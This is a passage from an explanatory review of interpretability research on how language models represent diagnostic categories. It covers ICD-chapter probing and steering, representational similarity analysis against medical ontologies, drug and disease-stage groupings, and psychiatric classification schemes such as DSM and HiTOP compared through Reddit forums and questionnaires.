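| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.443 | +0.0154 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.0057 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | 0.321 | +0.0015 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.0014 | 0.000 |
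| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.0193 | +0.025 |

The researchers say that all eleven models use the chapters, and the evidence is good for the first four models. For two of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the confidence interval includes zero. In MedGemma-4B, random directions did slightly better than the right chapter. The researchers suspect that this is because the SAE came from the model's parent.

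The last column can also be misleading. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, steering towards the right chapter raised the probability by 0.0015 and random directions lowered it by 0.032, a difference of 0.033. Nearly all of that difference comes from the drop under random directions. A direction built from real activations may disrupt a model less than an arbitrary one, whatever it represents. The shuffled and wrong-chapter directions also come from real activations, so their missing results would be the most useful comparison here.

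However, the pushes may have been too weak for the Gemma models, so the small effects don't show that these models don't use the chapters. Elsewhere, the study reports that the typical gap between chapters is about 18 units in Qwen3-8B-Base and 667 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, at the layers it steered there. The best setting for the Qwen model, a push of 30 units, is more than one and a half times its gap. The strongest push in the test, 100 units, is about 15% of the gap in the Gemma model.

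The effect also depends on how the direction is computed. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the plain difference between average activations inside and outside a chapter, computed without an SAE, raised the correct letter's probability by at most 0.003. The SAE version raised it by 0.038 at the same layer. Testing only the plain difference would have suggested that the model doesn't use the chapters.

In the Qwen models, steering worked best roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the network, even though the chapters are about equally readable throughout. In Qwen3-8B-Base, varying the push moved the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others that were just as readable. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) describes a similar difference between the best layers for reading and for steering in multimodal models. It suggests that information is easiest to change a little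 before it settles and becomes most readable, while later layers can still act on it.

The published prompt's list of options is also flawed. Eleven of the 17 options pair a chapter's name with another chapter's codes, and injuries have no option of their own. "Diseases of the Circulatory System", for instance, appears next to 460–519, the range for respiratory disease. A heart attack, code 410, therefore fits option H by name and option G by number. The correct answers probably follow the names, since only 89 notes belong to option G and a hospital with so few heart patients would be very unusual. But a model that followed the numbers would then be marked wrong, and steering may work partly by making the model more likely to follow the name.

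II-Medical-8B is the most striking case of a model not using information that a probe can read from its activations. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and got 6.2% right, close to the 5.9% expected from guessing. Yet just before the answer, its activations separated the right chapter from the wrong ones more clearly than those of any other model in the study. In a separate test, steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, but most of what a probe could read remained unused.

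### Written diagnoses and two clinicians

Choosing a letter is an artificial task, so the researchers also had three models write out a diagnosis for 1,624 notes each, with the push active at every token. Steering towards the true chapter produced 1.1 more correct diagnoses per hundred in Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.3 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 1.2 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, this time with a push scaled to the model. In all three, random directions did worse than the true chapter and wrong chapters did worse still, which is the study's best evidence that the particular chapter matters.

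The gains are small, though. The figures for Qwen3-8B-Base imply that about 46 wrong diagnoses became right and 28 right ones became wrong. The experiment also gives the model a strong hint, because someone has to know the right chapter to push towards it. The researchers argue that a hospital often knows the department in advance, but then it could simply put it in the prompt. On the multiple-choice task, a prompt that assigned the model the matching specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models and also moved their activations towards the right chapter.

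The last part of the study tests whether clinicians prefer answers in which the relevant chapter is more active. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles in three versions: with no assigned role, as a matching specialist and as a specialist in another field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. Before the rating began, the researchers recorded their prediction that, in each pair, the raters would prefer the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation.

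Excluding ties, the prediction was right for 55.7% of 194 judgments, which is compatible with chance. It was right more often when the two activations differed more, with 66% accuracy on the half of the pairs with the largest differences and 76% on the top quarter. That pattern is interesting but fragile, because the analysis plan mentions a split by type of comparison but not by size of difference, and the 76% is based on 50 judgments from two people who rated the same pairs. The activation may also just track whether an answer stays on topic. The raters complained that the model in the wrong role brought up blood diseases in response to questions about knees and backs, and such an answer would score lower on musculoskeletal activation even if the chapter played no part in producing it.

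### What the labels measure

The study tests only chapters, the coarsest level of the ICD, partly because the researchers doubted that a model's activations would distinguish individual codes. It therefore doesn't show whether a model that uses "circulatory disease" also uses "ischaemic heart disease" or "heart attack".

The notes also contain a section headed "Discharge Diagnosis". If the words "acute myocardial infarction" appear there, the model only has to match heart attacks to the right chapter. That still requires the category, but it is much easier than recognising a heart attack from the patient's symptoms and test results. Repeating the test without that section would show how much the results depend on it.

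The labels also reflect billing, not just illness. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, the documentation for this part of the database, the codes are the diagnoses the hospital billed for, and trained staff assign them from the signed notes. A patient with pneumonia and heart failure gets one main code, and payment rules can influence which one. A probe trained on these labels may therefore partly measure coders' habits. To limit this, the researchers kept only the main code, since the longer lists often include old diagnoses and entries added for billing.

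### When the answer format gets in the way

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models give their answers in triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, they gave three models 60 patient cases in two formats. Both described the patient identically, but one ended with four lettered options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department, and the other let the model answer freely.

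Removing the answer options affected the two models in opposite ways. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55% to 72% of cases, while the larger Gemma 3 12B's fell from 82% to 72%. Much of the smaller model's problem was the layout of the options, since its accuracy with them rose to 70% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation.

Three features that respond to medical text were active on the patient's description in both formats. This was partly unavoidable, because a language model processes text from left to right, so options that come after the description cannot affect the activations on it. More informatively, all three features were inactive at the last token before the answer in all 60 cases. A probe for emergencies also did worse there. With the options present, its AUC fell from 0.95 on the description to 0.87 at the last token in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.99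 to 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B, and from 1.00 to 0.53 in Qwen3-8B.

Despite the last figure, information about urgency must have reached Qwen3-8B's answers somehow, because the model chose an acceptable option in 45 of the 60 cases, including five of the eight where the patient could safely stay at home. The probe may have missed this information, since it read only one layer, through an SAE that reconstructs Qwen's activations with an error of about 34%. Later layers could also have got it from the description through attention.

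Fraile Navarro and colleagues then estimated how much each feature would raise or lower the four letters if it acted on the output directly, skipping the remaining layers. Features that peak on the options and instructions accounted for 93% of the total in Gemma 3 4B and 92% in Gemma 3 12B, and the medical features accounted for none. The interventions don't show that the format drives the decision, though. Removing the three features most closely tied to the format, or steering against the format's direction, changed at most two of Gemma 3 4B's 60 answers. The removal took away only about 0.4% of the activation's length on average, so it is weak evidence for or against the format's role.

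This matters for the chapter study because its multiple-choice test added the chapter directions at the same position, the last token before the answer. If a model normally gets the diagnosis by attending to the note's tokens, adding the directions at the last token can show that they are able to affect the answer without showing that the answer usually depends on them. Deleting the chapter directions from the note's tokens, as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech, would test that dependence more directly. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* reports no such deletion.

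## Similarity between diseases and drugs in models and in coding systems

Probes and steering deal with one category at a time. The third sense of sharing a category concerns the whole arrangement, or whether diseases that experts place close together are also close together in the model. The evidence that they are is moderate at best, and it depends on whether "close" means that two diseases are of the same kind or that the same patients tend to have both.

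### Comparing two tables of distances

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers and an ICD code is a label, so researchers can't compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the distances between concepts in the model with the distances between the same concepts in the coding system. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method for neuroscience, where researchers had no obvious way to match the units of a computer model to measurements of brain activity.

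Write $D^M_{ij} = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$ for the distance between the activations for diseases $i$ and $j$, and $D^O_{ij}$ for their distance in the ontology. The RSA score is the correlation between the two over all pairs:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(D^M_{ij},\, D^O_{ij}\big), \qquad i < j$$

Here $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends ranks because we rarely have good reason to expect the two kinds of distance to be proportional.

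Take four diseases and count the steps between them in ICD-10. Heart attack and angina are in the same block, so the path between them goes one step up and one step down. Varicose veins are in another block of the circulatory chapter, four steps from either. Appendicitis is in another chapter, six steps from all three. The model's distances in this table are invented:

| Pair | Steps in ICD-10 | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
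|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, angina | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Heart attack, varicose veins | 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Angina, varicose veins | 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Heart attack, appendicitis | 6 | 5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Angina, appendicitis | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Varicose veins, appendicitis | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 6 |

Tied pairs share their average rank. Both columns of ranks average 3.5. Subtracting 3.5 from every rank, multiplying the two results in each row and adding up gives 7.5. The squares add up to 15 for the ICD and 17.5 for the model, so

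$$\rho = \frac{7.5}{\sqrt{15 \times 17.5}} \approx 0.46.$$

Each disease appears in three of the six distances, so the distances can't be treated as separate observations when testing whether 0.46 could be luck. A permutation test instead shuffles the disease names in one table and recalculates the correlation each time. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four names, 8 (including the real one) give at least 0.46, so $p = 8/24 \approx 0.33$. The highest correlation, 0.77, comes from swapping appendicitis with varicose veins. The odd one out in this model is therefore varicose veins, the only one of the four that is rarely urgent.

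Four diseases are too few for a permutation test to give a convincing result. Swapping heart attack and angina leaves the ICD distances unchanged, so even a perfect match would occur in at least two of the 24 possible orderings, and $p$ could not fall below 0.083. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, and their software uses a minimum of 20.

Another problem is that ontologies produce many ties. A model that put all these pairs in the right order, with no ties of its own, would still score only 0.93. With many ties, Spearman's correlation can also give a crude scheme a higher score than a more accurate one. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two simple groupings scored higher than the structure that had generated the data. They recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, for such comparisons.

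### Measuring distance in an ontology

Counting steps assumes that all steps are the same size. *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 1995) gives two counterexamples from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. One step leads from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and one step also leads from "phytoplankton" to the much broader "living thing".

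Resnik's alternative uses how common a category is. Let $p(c)$ be the chance that a random case falls under category $c$. The information content of $c$ is $-\log p(c)$, which is zero for the category that contains everything and grows as categories get rarer. The similarity of two concepts is the information content of their most informative shared ancestor:

$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \max_{c \,\in\, S(c_1, c_2)} \big[-\log p(c)\big],$$

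where $S(c_1, c_2)$ is the set of categories that contain both. Because the formula takes a maximum, it also works with the multiple parents in SNOMED CT.

Suppose a hospital records 10,000 diagnoses, of which 2,000 are circulatory and 500 of those are ischaemic heart disease. Heart attack and angina share the ischaemic block, so their similarity is $-\ln(0.05) \approx 3.0$. Heart attack and varicose veins share only the chapter, which gives $-\ln(0.2) \approx 1.6$. Heart attack and appendicitis share no chapter, so they score 0. In a heart clinic where half of all diagnoses are ischaemic, the similarity of heart attack and angina would drop to 0.7. The measure depends on whose cases you count as well as on the ontology.

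Resnik compared the measure with people's ratings of 28 pairs of nouns. Its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.66 for counting steps and 0.90 for other people's ratings. A logarithmic version of path length did better than Resnik's measure on those pairs but worse on a larger set. Neither measure is clearly right, so an RSA result is always relative to the measure used.

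### The same kind of disease or the same patients

Hypertension and type 2 diabetes are in different ICD chapters, yet many patients have both. *xMICD* (2026) distinguishes similarity computed from the ICD hierarchy from similarity learned from clinical data, which can reflect how often diseases occur together. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) measures how well 11 sets of embeddings match each kind of similarity, using the records of about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank.

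For each condition, they took its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding and 150 random conditions. They correlated each pair's closeness in the embedding with its Resnik similarity, and separately with how often the two conditions occurred in the same patient. They calculated $p(c)$ from the number of categories below $c$ instead of the number of cases, so a branch that specialists have divided finely is treated as common even if its diseases are rare.

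| Embedding | What it learned from | Match with ontology | Match with co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinBERT | Medical articles and hospital notes | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| BioGPT | Medical articles | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| BioGPT, also given the names of broader categories | Medical articles | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Which conditions occur in the same patients | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Node2Vec | The links of the ontology | 0.70 | 0.46 |
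| KEEP | The ontology, then patient records | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Some of these scores are close to circular, because Elhussein and colleagues scored Node2Vec against the ontology it learned from and GloVe against the co-occurrence counts it learned from. The most informative results are BioGPT's 0.48, reached using only the names of conditions, and GloVe's 0.55, reached without using any names.

Even these scores may be too high. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" share most of their words as well as a parent, and the comparison includes no simple measure of word overlap. GloVe's score has a different weakness, because its patient data contain a little of the ontology. When a diagnosis was too deep in the ontology, the researchers replaced it with all its parents that were in their graph, so a single diagnosis with two such parents makes those two categories co-occur.

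The two kinds of diabetes also show why the standards give different results. They are close in the ontology, but a patient normally has only one of them. Type 1 diabetes and the kidney damage it causes are far apart in the ontology but often occur in the same person. In another test, Elhussein and colleagues listed conditions related to type 1 diabetes, mostly complications and accompanying conditions, and counted how many each model placed closer to it than 95% of random conditions. The share was 82% for GloVe and 27% for Node2Vec.

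BioGPT also reached 27%, but adding the names of broader categories to its input lowered this to 18%. The same addition lowered BioClinBERT's figure from 27% to 2%. Moving a disease closer to related diseases in the hierarchy can evidently move it away from its complications. The standards don't always conflict, though, since the added names raised BioGPT's co-occurrence score across all conditions.

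Clinicians' judgments are a third standard. *ClinVec* (Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) built vectors for medical codes from a graph of medical knowledge, without a language model. Clinicians rated how relevant some 3,700 codes were to 96 diseases, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average similarity between the vectors was 0.30 for codes rated 1, 0.53 for those rated 2, and between 0.58 and 0.63 for those rated 3 to 5. So the vectors separate unrelated codes from related ones but barely capture how relevant a related code is. Some of the clearest mismatches involved neighbouring parts of the body. For example, the vectors for thyroid conditions were close to those for salivary gland cancer, though clinicians saw little connection.

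The text models in the *KEEP* comparison are small and old. BioClinBERT (2019) has about 110 million parameters and BioGPT (2022) has about 350 million, far fewer than any model in the study of diagnostic chapters. *KEEP* also took BioClinBERT's embedding from a special token at the start of the text, and the model's training doesn't directly reward giving similar phrases similar vectors there. *SMI* (2026) reports a comparable weakness in BioBERT, another model of that generation. Clusters of its embeddings for ICD codes agreed with the major disease categories at only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

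Elhussein and colleagues suggest that the language models did badly on co-occurrence because their training data came from American and Chinese healthcare, while the test patients were British. A simpler explanation may be that the models were given only names, and the words "type 2 diabetes" and "hypertension" don't indicate that the two conditions often occur together. A larger model might have learned that link from its training text.

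### Asking larger models which diseases go together

Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Interconnections Between Diseases*, tested three much larger models by asking them questions rather than reading their activations. For each of roughly 1,700 ICD-10 categories, they asked DeepSeek-V3, YandexGPT-5 and Qwen-3-235B which other categories were likely to appear in the same patient's record. They compared the answers with links between categories found by seven other methods, which used hospital records in MIMIC-IV, the wording of the ICD's descriptions, or smaller medical models.

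None of the 21 correlations exceeded 0.115. DeepSeek's links, for example, had a correlation of 0.079 with the results of a statistical test for diagnoses that follow one another in patients' records more often than expected by chance. Their correlation with BERT's measure of how similar the descriptions are was −0.034. The researchers conclude that large language models have limited potential for discovering new links between diseases.

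That conclusion is too strong, because the format of the answers may account for much of the result. A model that lists a few categories leaves all the others tied at zero. If the model links a fraction $q$ of the pairs and the other method has no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation is $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$. With 1,646 categories, this maximum is about 0.13 for 10 links per category and about 0.41 for 100, even if the model picks exactly the right links. We therefore can't judge how much the models know from the low correlations.

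The other methods also did poorly when judged against the patient records. When the researchers treated the strongest 5% of links in the statistical test as correct, the three large models' average precision was 0.050 to 0.055, compared with about 0.05 for guessing. Med-BERT, a model trained on patients' sequences of codes, scored 0.053, no better than BERT with no medical training.

Lung cancer shows how much two reasonable standards of similarity can differ. In the hospital records, it often occurs with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, lipid disorders and chronic heart disease. So does prostate cancer, since all of these conditions are common in older patients. Med-BERT, YandexGPT and a search engine's text embeddings instead linked lung cancer to conditions such as cancers of the windpipe, larynx and stomach, which are near it in the ICD or in the body.

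### Drugs by specialty and diseases by stage

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, gave five large models short prompts such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and recorded the activations at every layer. They then examined whether the activations for different drugs group by the medical specialty that uses them or by their mechanism of action. For instance, atorvastatin and amlodipine are both heart drugs, but atorvastatin lowers cholesterol while amlodipine relaxes blood vessels.

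They measured the grouping with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a drug's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average score at the best layer was 0.19 ± 0.13 for specialty and 0.07 ± 0.08 for mechanism. In the other four models, the two scores differed by at most 0.03.

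This is weak evidence for a preference. Both of Llama's scores are low, their ranges overlap, and the researchers picked the best of 80 layers for each. The comparison may also favour the scheme with fewer groups, because a drug is more likely to be close to another group when there are more of them. But specialty also scored higher in all six medical models that Marinescu and colleagues tested separately, although several of those are versions of Llama. Wording is unlikely to explain the result, because drugs with the same mechanism often have similar names, such as atorvastatin and simvastatin, and a model that relied on spelling would tend to group them by mechanism.

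The same study examined how models arrange the stages of a disease. It described Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and the lung disease COPD in nine sentences each, from "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" to death. If the arrangement followed the course of the disease, stage 3 would be the closest to stage 1 once stage 2 was excluded. In Llama, the closest stage averaged 6.25 at the best layer and about 7 across all layers. For Parkinson's disease, it was stage 7 at most layers, so the sentence about a patient who cannot walk unaided was closer to the sentence about a healthy person than the sentence about a patient with stiffness was.

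Marinescu and colleagues describe this progression as circular, but the wording of the sentences may produce that pattern. The Parkinson's sentence for stage 7, "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", is the first since stage 1 to begin with "Someone is". Those in between begin with "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". The COPD sentences fit this explanation less well, because stage 4 already begins with "Someone is" and later stages were still closer to healthy. With only one sentence per stage, the experiment can't separate the effect of the illness from that of the phrasing. Testing several paraphrases of each stage would help.

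### What maps of activations can hide

Many claims about grouping are based on plots. Ermilova and colleagues plotted diseases in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. Med-BERT's diseases formed the clearest clusters, which closely matched the ICD chapters. A t-SNE plot can't show how strong the clusters are, though such a match would be striking for a model trained on codes without their descriptions.

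Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same perfectly clustered plot can come from data with strong clusters or with almost none, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change what t-SNE draws. Suppose two diseases in the same group are always 1 unit apart and two in different groups are always 2 units apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the score to 0.015.

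Rank-based RSA has the same limitation, because adding the constant doesn't change the order of the distances. A model in which all diseases are almost equally far apart can therefore get a high RSA score. Since the score measures only whether the order is right, a measure of how strongly the model groups diseases is worth reporting alongside it.

The proof doesn't cover UMAP, the related method that Marinescu and colleagues used. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against treating the distances between clusters in either kind of plot as real distances, which researchers often do. Calculating a silhouette score after the projection doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), a UMAP plot got the best silhouette score even though it had lost the relationships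 between the clusters.

Marinescu and colleagues reduced this risk by calculating their silhouette scores in 30 dimensions instead of two. But those 30 dimensions also come from UMAP, which can distort distances and make groups look tighter than they are. Calculating the scores on the original activations would show whether the difference between specialty and mechanism comes from Llama or from UMAP.

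## Psychiatric diagnosis, where expert schemes disagree

An RSA score depends on both the model and the ontology, and experts in psychiatry disagree about the ontology. The DSM sorts people into disorders. A rival scheme, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), places them on scales and groups some symptoms differently. No model can match both schemes perfectly, and where a model differs from one, it may agree with the other.

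### Disorders, dimensions and symptoms

The DSM's definition of a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations that meet this requirement, and two people with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Yet depression and anxiety disorders occur together more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the line between them may be in the wrong place. In APS Observer's *Reclassifying Psychopathology*, the psychologist Aidan Wright calls the diagnostic system both too specific and too general. It remains in use partly because insurers and researchers need a yes-or-no answer.

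Wright and others introduced HiTOP in 2017. It uses correlations to group symptoms that tend to occur in the same people into syndromes, and related syndromes into broader groups. Above these are six core "spectra", with a general factor at the top. The internalizing spectrum covers both depression and anxiety, so their overlap is no longer puzzling. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains that in HiTOP a person has a level of severity on each dimension instead of having or lacking a diagnosis.

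HiTOP grew out of research on DSM diagnoses. Miri Forbes, another of its founders, came to find this "pretty ironic", so she, Baillie and colleagues started again from single symptoms in *Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025). They broke the DSM-5 into its criteria, turned these into 680 first-person statements, and asked 14,762 people how true each one had been of them over the past year. The statements came in random order, whereas earlier questionnaires tended to keep the symptoms of a disorder together, which may lead people to answer them alike. The researchers then grouped the symptoms with two clustering methods and kept the groups that both produced.

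The commentary *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that the clustering produced 139 syndromes and left 81 symptoms that joined none of them. Above the syndromes were 27 subfactors and eight spectra, which largely resembled the upper levels of HiTOP. Some DSM disorders emerged as coherent syndromes, but major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not. The symptoms of depression fell under distress, cognitive impairment, disturbed sleep and disturbed eating. Many people have these symptoms together, but the nine on the DSM's list don't form a more distinctive combination than many others.

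The survey could have missed some disorders whose symptoms do occur together. It relied on self-report, so it left out signs that a clinician has to observe, and it did not distinguish insomnia caused by alcohol withdrawal from insomnia caused by anxiety. The statements also omitted when symptoms began and how long they lasted, so a disorder distinguished mainly by its course would have been hard to find.

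HiTOP isn't settled either. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* built another hierarchy from questionnaire answers that only partly matched HiTOP. Sears (2026) reports in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* that the American Psychiatric Association is planning the next edition of the DSM. In JAMA Psychiatry, Fried (2026) doubts that any single classification can serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well.

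### Seventeen forums and a table of symptoms

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, used RSA to compare language models with a table of psychiatric symptoms. They collected posts from 28 Reddit forums, of which 17 concern mental health (such as r/depression and r/ptsd) and 11 are controls (such as r/jokes and r/personalfinance). They embedded the posts with the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding, averaged the embeddings for each forum, and measured the distances between the averages.

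For the expert side, two people, one trained in clinical psychology and one in computational linguistics, marked which of 14 symptoms characterise each forum. They used the DSM-5, the forums' own descriptions and a research framework for mental disorders. The distance between two forums is the share of their symptoms that they don't have in common:

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

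The researchers also trained each model further to name the forum a post came from, and then repeated the comparison. The results were as follows:

| Forums compared | 0.6B, before training | 0.6B, after | 4B, before training | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mental-health forums | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All 28 | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| All 28, controlling for the split between mental health and other subjects | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |
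| All 28, controlling for topic | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The scores for all 28 forums are the highest but the least informative, because 242 of the 378 pairs include at least one control forum, and the control forums have no symptoms by design. On those pairs, agreement with the symptom table can only show that a model distinguishes mental health from other subjects. A table that recorded only that distinction would correlate with the symptom table at 0.71, slightly higher than the smaller model's score before training. Zhu and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the scores for the 17 mental-health forums as their main result.

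Those scores are respectable, and they rose after training even though the models learned only forum names and were never given the symptoms. This kind of training pushes forums apart when their posts are easy to distinguish, so forums with similar posts stay close, and these tend to share symptoms. But a few unusual forums can strongly influence scores computed from 136 pairs. The table gives r/autism a single symptom, social withdrawal, which puts it far from all 16 other forums, so a model scores higher just by setting r/autism apart. The published confidence intervals come from resampling posts, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a different set of forums.

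Zhu and colleagues also controlled for topic by finding groups of words that tend to occur together and comparing forums by their mix of these groups. This lowered the scores by almost 0.3, more than controls for emotional tone or writing style did. The size of the drop implies that they ran this control on all 28 forums, so the remaining scores may still partly reflect the easy distinction between mental health forums and the others. It is also hard to tell whether the control removes too much or too little, because topics and symptoms overlap. In a post about lying awake at night, for example, removing the topic of sleep also removes much of the evidence of insomnia.

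The researchers deny that their table is a clinical ontology. It leaves out severity, changes over time and disorders that occur together, and the people who post in a forum may not have the condition it is named after. Some of the distances in the table would surprise a clinician:

| Pair of forums | Symptoms in common | Symptoms in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, ADHD | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
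| Anxiety, health anxiety | 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Anxiety, social anxiety | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Depression, bipolar disorder | 8 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Depression, schizophrenia | 7 | 9 | 0.22 |

The list of 14 symptoms leaves out hallucinations, delusions and mania. Without them, schizophrenia's nearest neighbour is depression, and bipolar disorder differs from depression only in lacking social withdrawal. A model that placed social anxiety next to anxiety in general would score lower. The score of 0.763 therefore shows agreement with a rough list of shared symptoms, and a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean a better grasp of psychiatry.

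### Looking for HiTOP on Reddit

*Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities* tests HiTOP in a similar way, using 87,007 posts by more than 55,000 people in 27 forums. The researchers asked whether HiTOP reflects mental illness or only the questionnaires behind it. They used embeddings to measure how similar the forums were, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the similarities.

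The most detailed factors resembled HiTOP's spectra, including internalizing, thought disorder and substance use, but the broader factors did not. The most general one reflected whether people attributed their problems to themselves or to something outside them, whereas HiTOP's general factor reflects the tendency of all kinds of symptoms to occur in the same people. How someone explains a problem affects what they write, perhaps more than it affects which symptoms they have.

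This support for HiTOP from ordinary language isn't fully independent of expert views. The embedding model learned which words are similar from a large body of text, which may well include psychology textbooks that discuss anxiety and depression together. The forums also represent existing diagnoses and traits, so both Reddit studies test only how those labels group. Neither can test whether the symptoms of depression form a single disorder, the point on which Forbes and colleagues depart most sharply from the DSM.

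*The Structure of Psychopathology on Reddit* (Evkoski, 2026) links psychiatric disorders by which forums people post in, without using the text of their posts. It covers 545,330 users and 114 forums, matched to 49 ICD-10 disorders. Two disorders counted as linked if more people posted in forums for both than chance would predict. Of the 159 links, 106 crossed the ICD's broad categories. Only 13% of links appeared both in this network and in one built from shared ICD-10 diagnostic criteria.

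Some of the differences are unlikely to come from illness. Opioid forums shared fewer posters than expected with the forums for 7 of the 12 anxiety, stress and related disorders, although earlier research finds strong links between anxiety and opioid use. Evkoski suggests stigma as one reason. In the embedding studies, shared posters could make a model represent two forums as more similar, because they bring their vocabulary and style to both. Zhu and colleagues controlled for style but not for shared posters.

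### Questionnaires and the people who answer them

Questionnaires offer a closer comparison, since answers show which symptoms occur in the same people. A model's embeddings of the questions predict which symptoms these are well. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* looked at a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. For 95% of the items, the item with the most strongly correlated answers was among the three closest in meaning, compared with about 7% for three items picked at random. Hommel and Arslan trained a model to predict correlations from wording. According to *semanticfa* (2026), the model's predictions for psychology questionnaires more generally correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for pairs of single items and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales.

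These results could mean that the models have learned which symptoms go together, or that people give similar answers to similar sentences. *Language or Syndrome?* compared embeddings with the answers of 985 people and found similar clusters and a similar general factor in both. However, the answers were more strongly associated with people's mental-health histories, so the embeddings missed some of the clinically useful information in the answers.

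*Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* used a new questionnaire that the models could not have seen in training. It covered 71 dimensions of psychopathology, and 780 people completed it. The researchers grouped the items by their embeddings from two models, and also had ChatGPT sort them. The groupings aligned with 77% of the factors in people's answers. The researchers also identified 16 misalignments, which they attribute to grouping symptoms by surface similarity rather than by shared psychological mechanism. They treat the models as a record of what society believes about mental illness, and on that view the misalignments are popular mistakes that the models learned.

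Clinicians provide another standard. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) had three experts assign each questionnaire item to a symptom, so that "I find it hard to focus" might go under poor concentration. The study then grouped the same items with sBERT, which produces sentence embeddings, and with GPT-3.5, which chose from a list of symptoms. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

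| Questionnaires about | Experts with each other | GPT-3.5 with experts | sBERT with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult depression | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Childhood depression | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Risk of psychosis | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mania | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Sleep disorders | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In every row, the experts agreed more with each other than with either model, even though the comparison favoured the models. The first column compares individual experts with each other, while the other two compare each model with the experts' combined grouping, which should contain fewer individual errors. But agreement among the experts varies widely. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, it is so low that GPT-3.5 comes close to it and no model could match all three experts well.

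Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Their scores also measure different abilities. GPT-3.5 was given the names of the symptoms, so its score shows whether it can apply an expert scheme. Only sBERT's groups came from the model's own arrangement of the items, although the researchers set the number of groups. sBERT scored lower than GPT-3.5 in five of the six rows, which is consistent with a difference between applying an ontology when asked and representing concepts that way internally.

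### The structure of illness or the structure of writing

All these matches could arise because models have learned how mental illness is structured, or because they have learned how people write about it. The two explanations overlap, since people write about their symptoms, such as being unable to sleep. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) comes closest to separating them.

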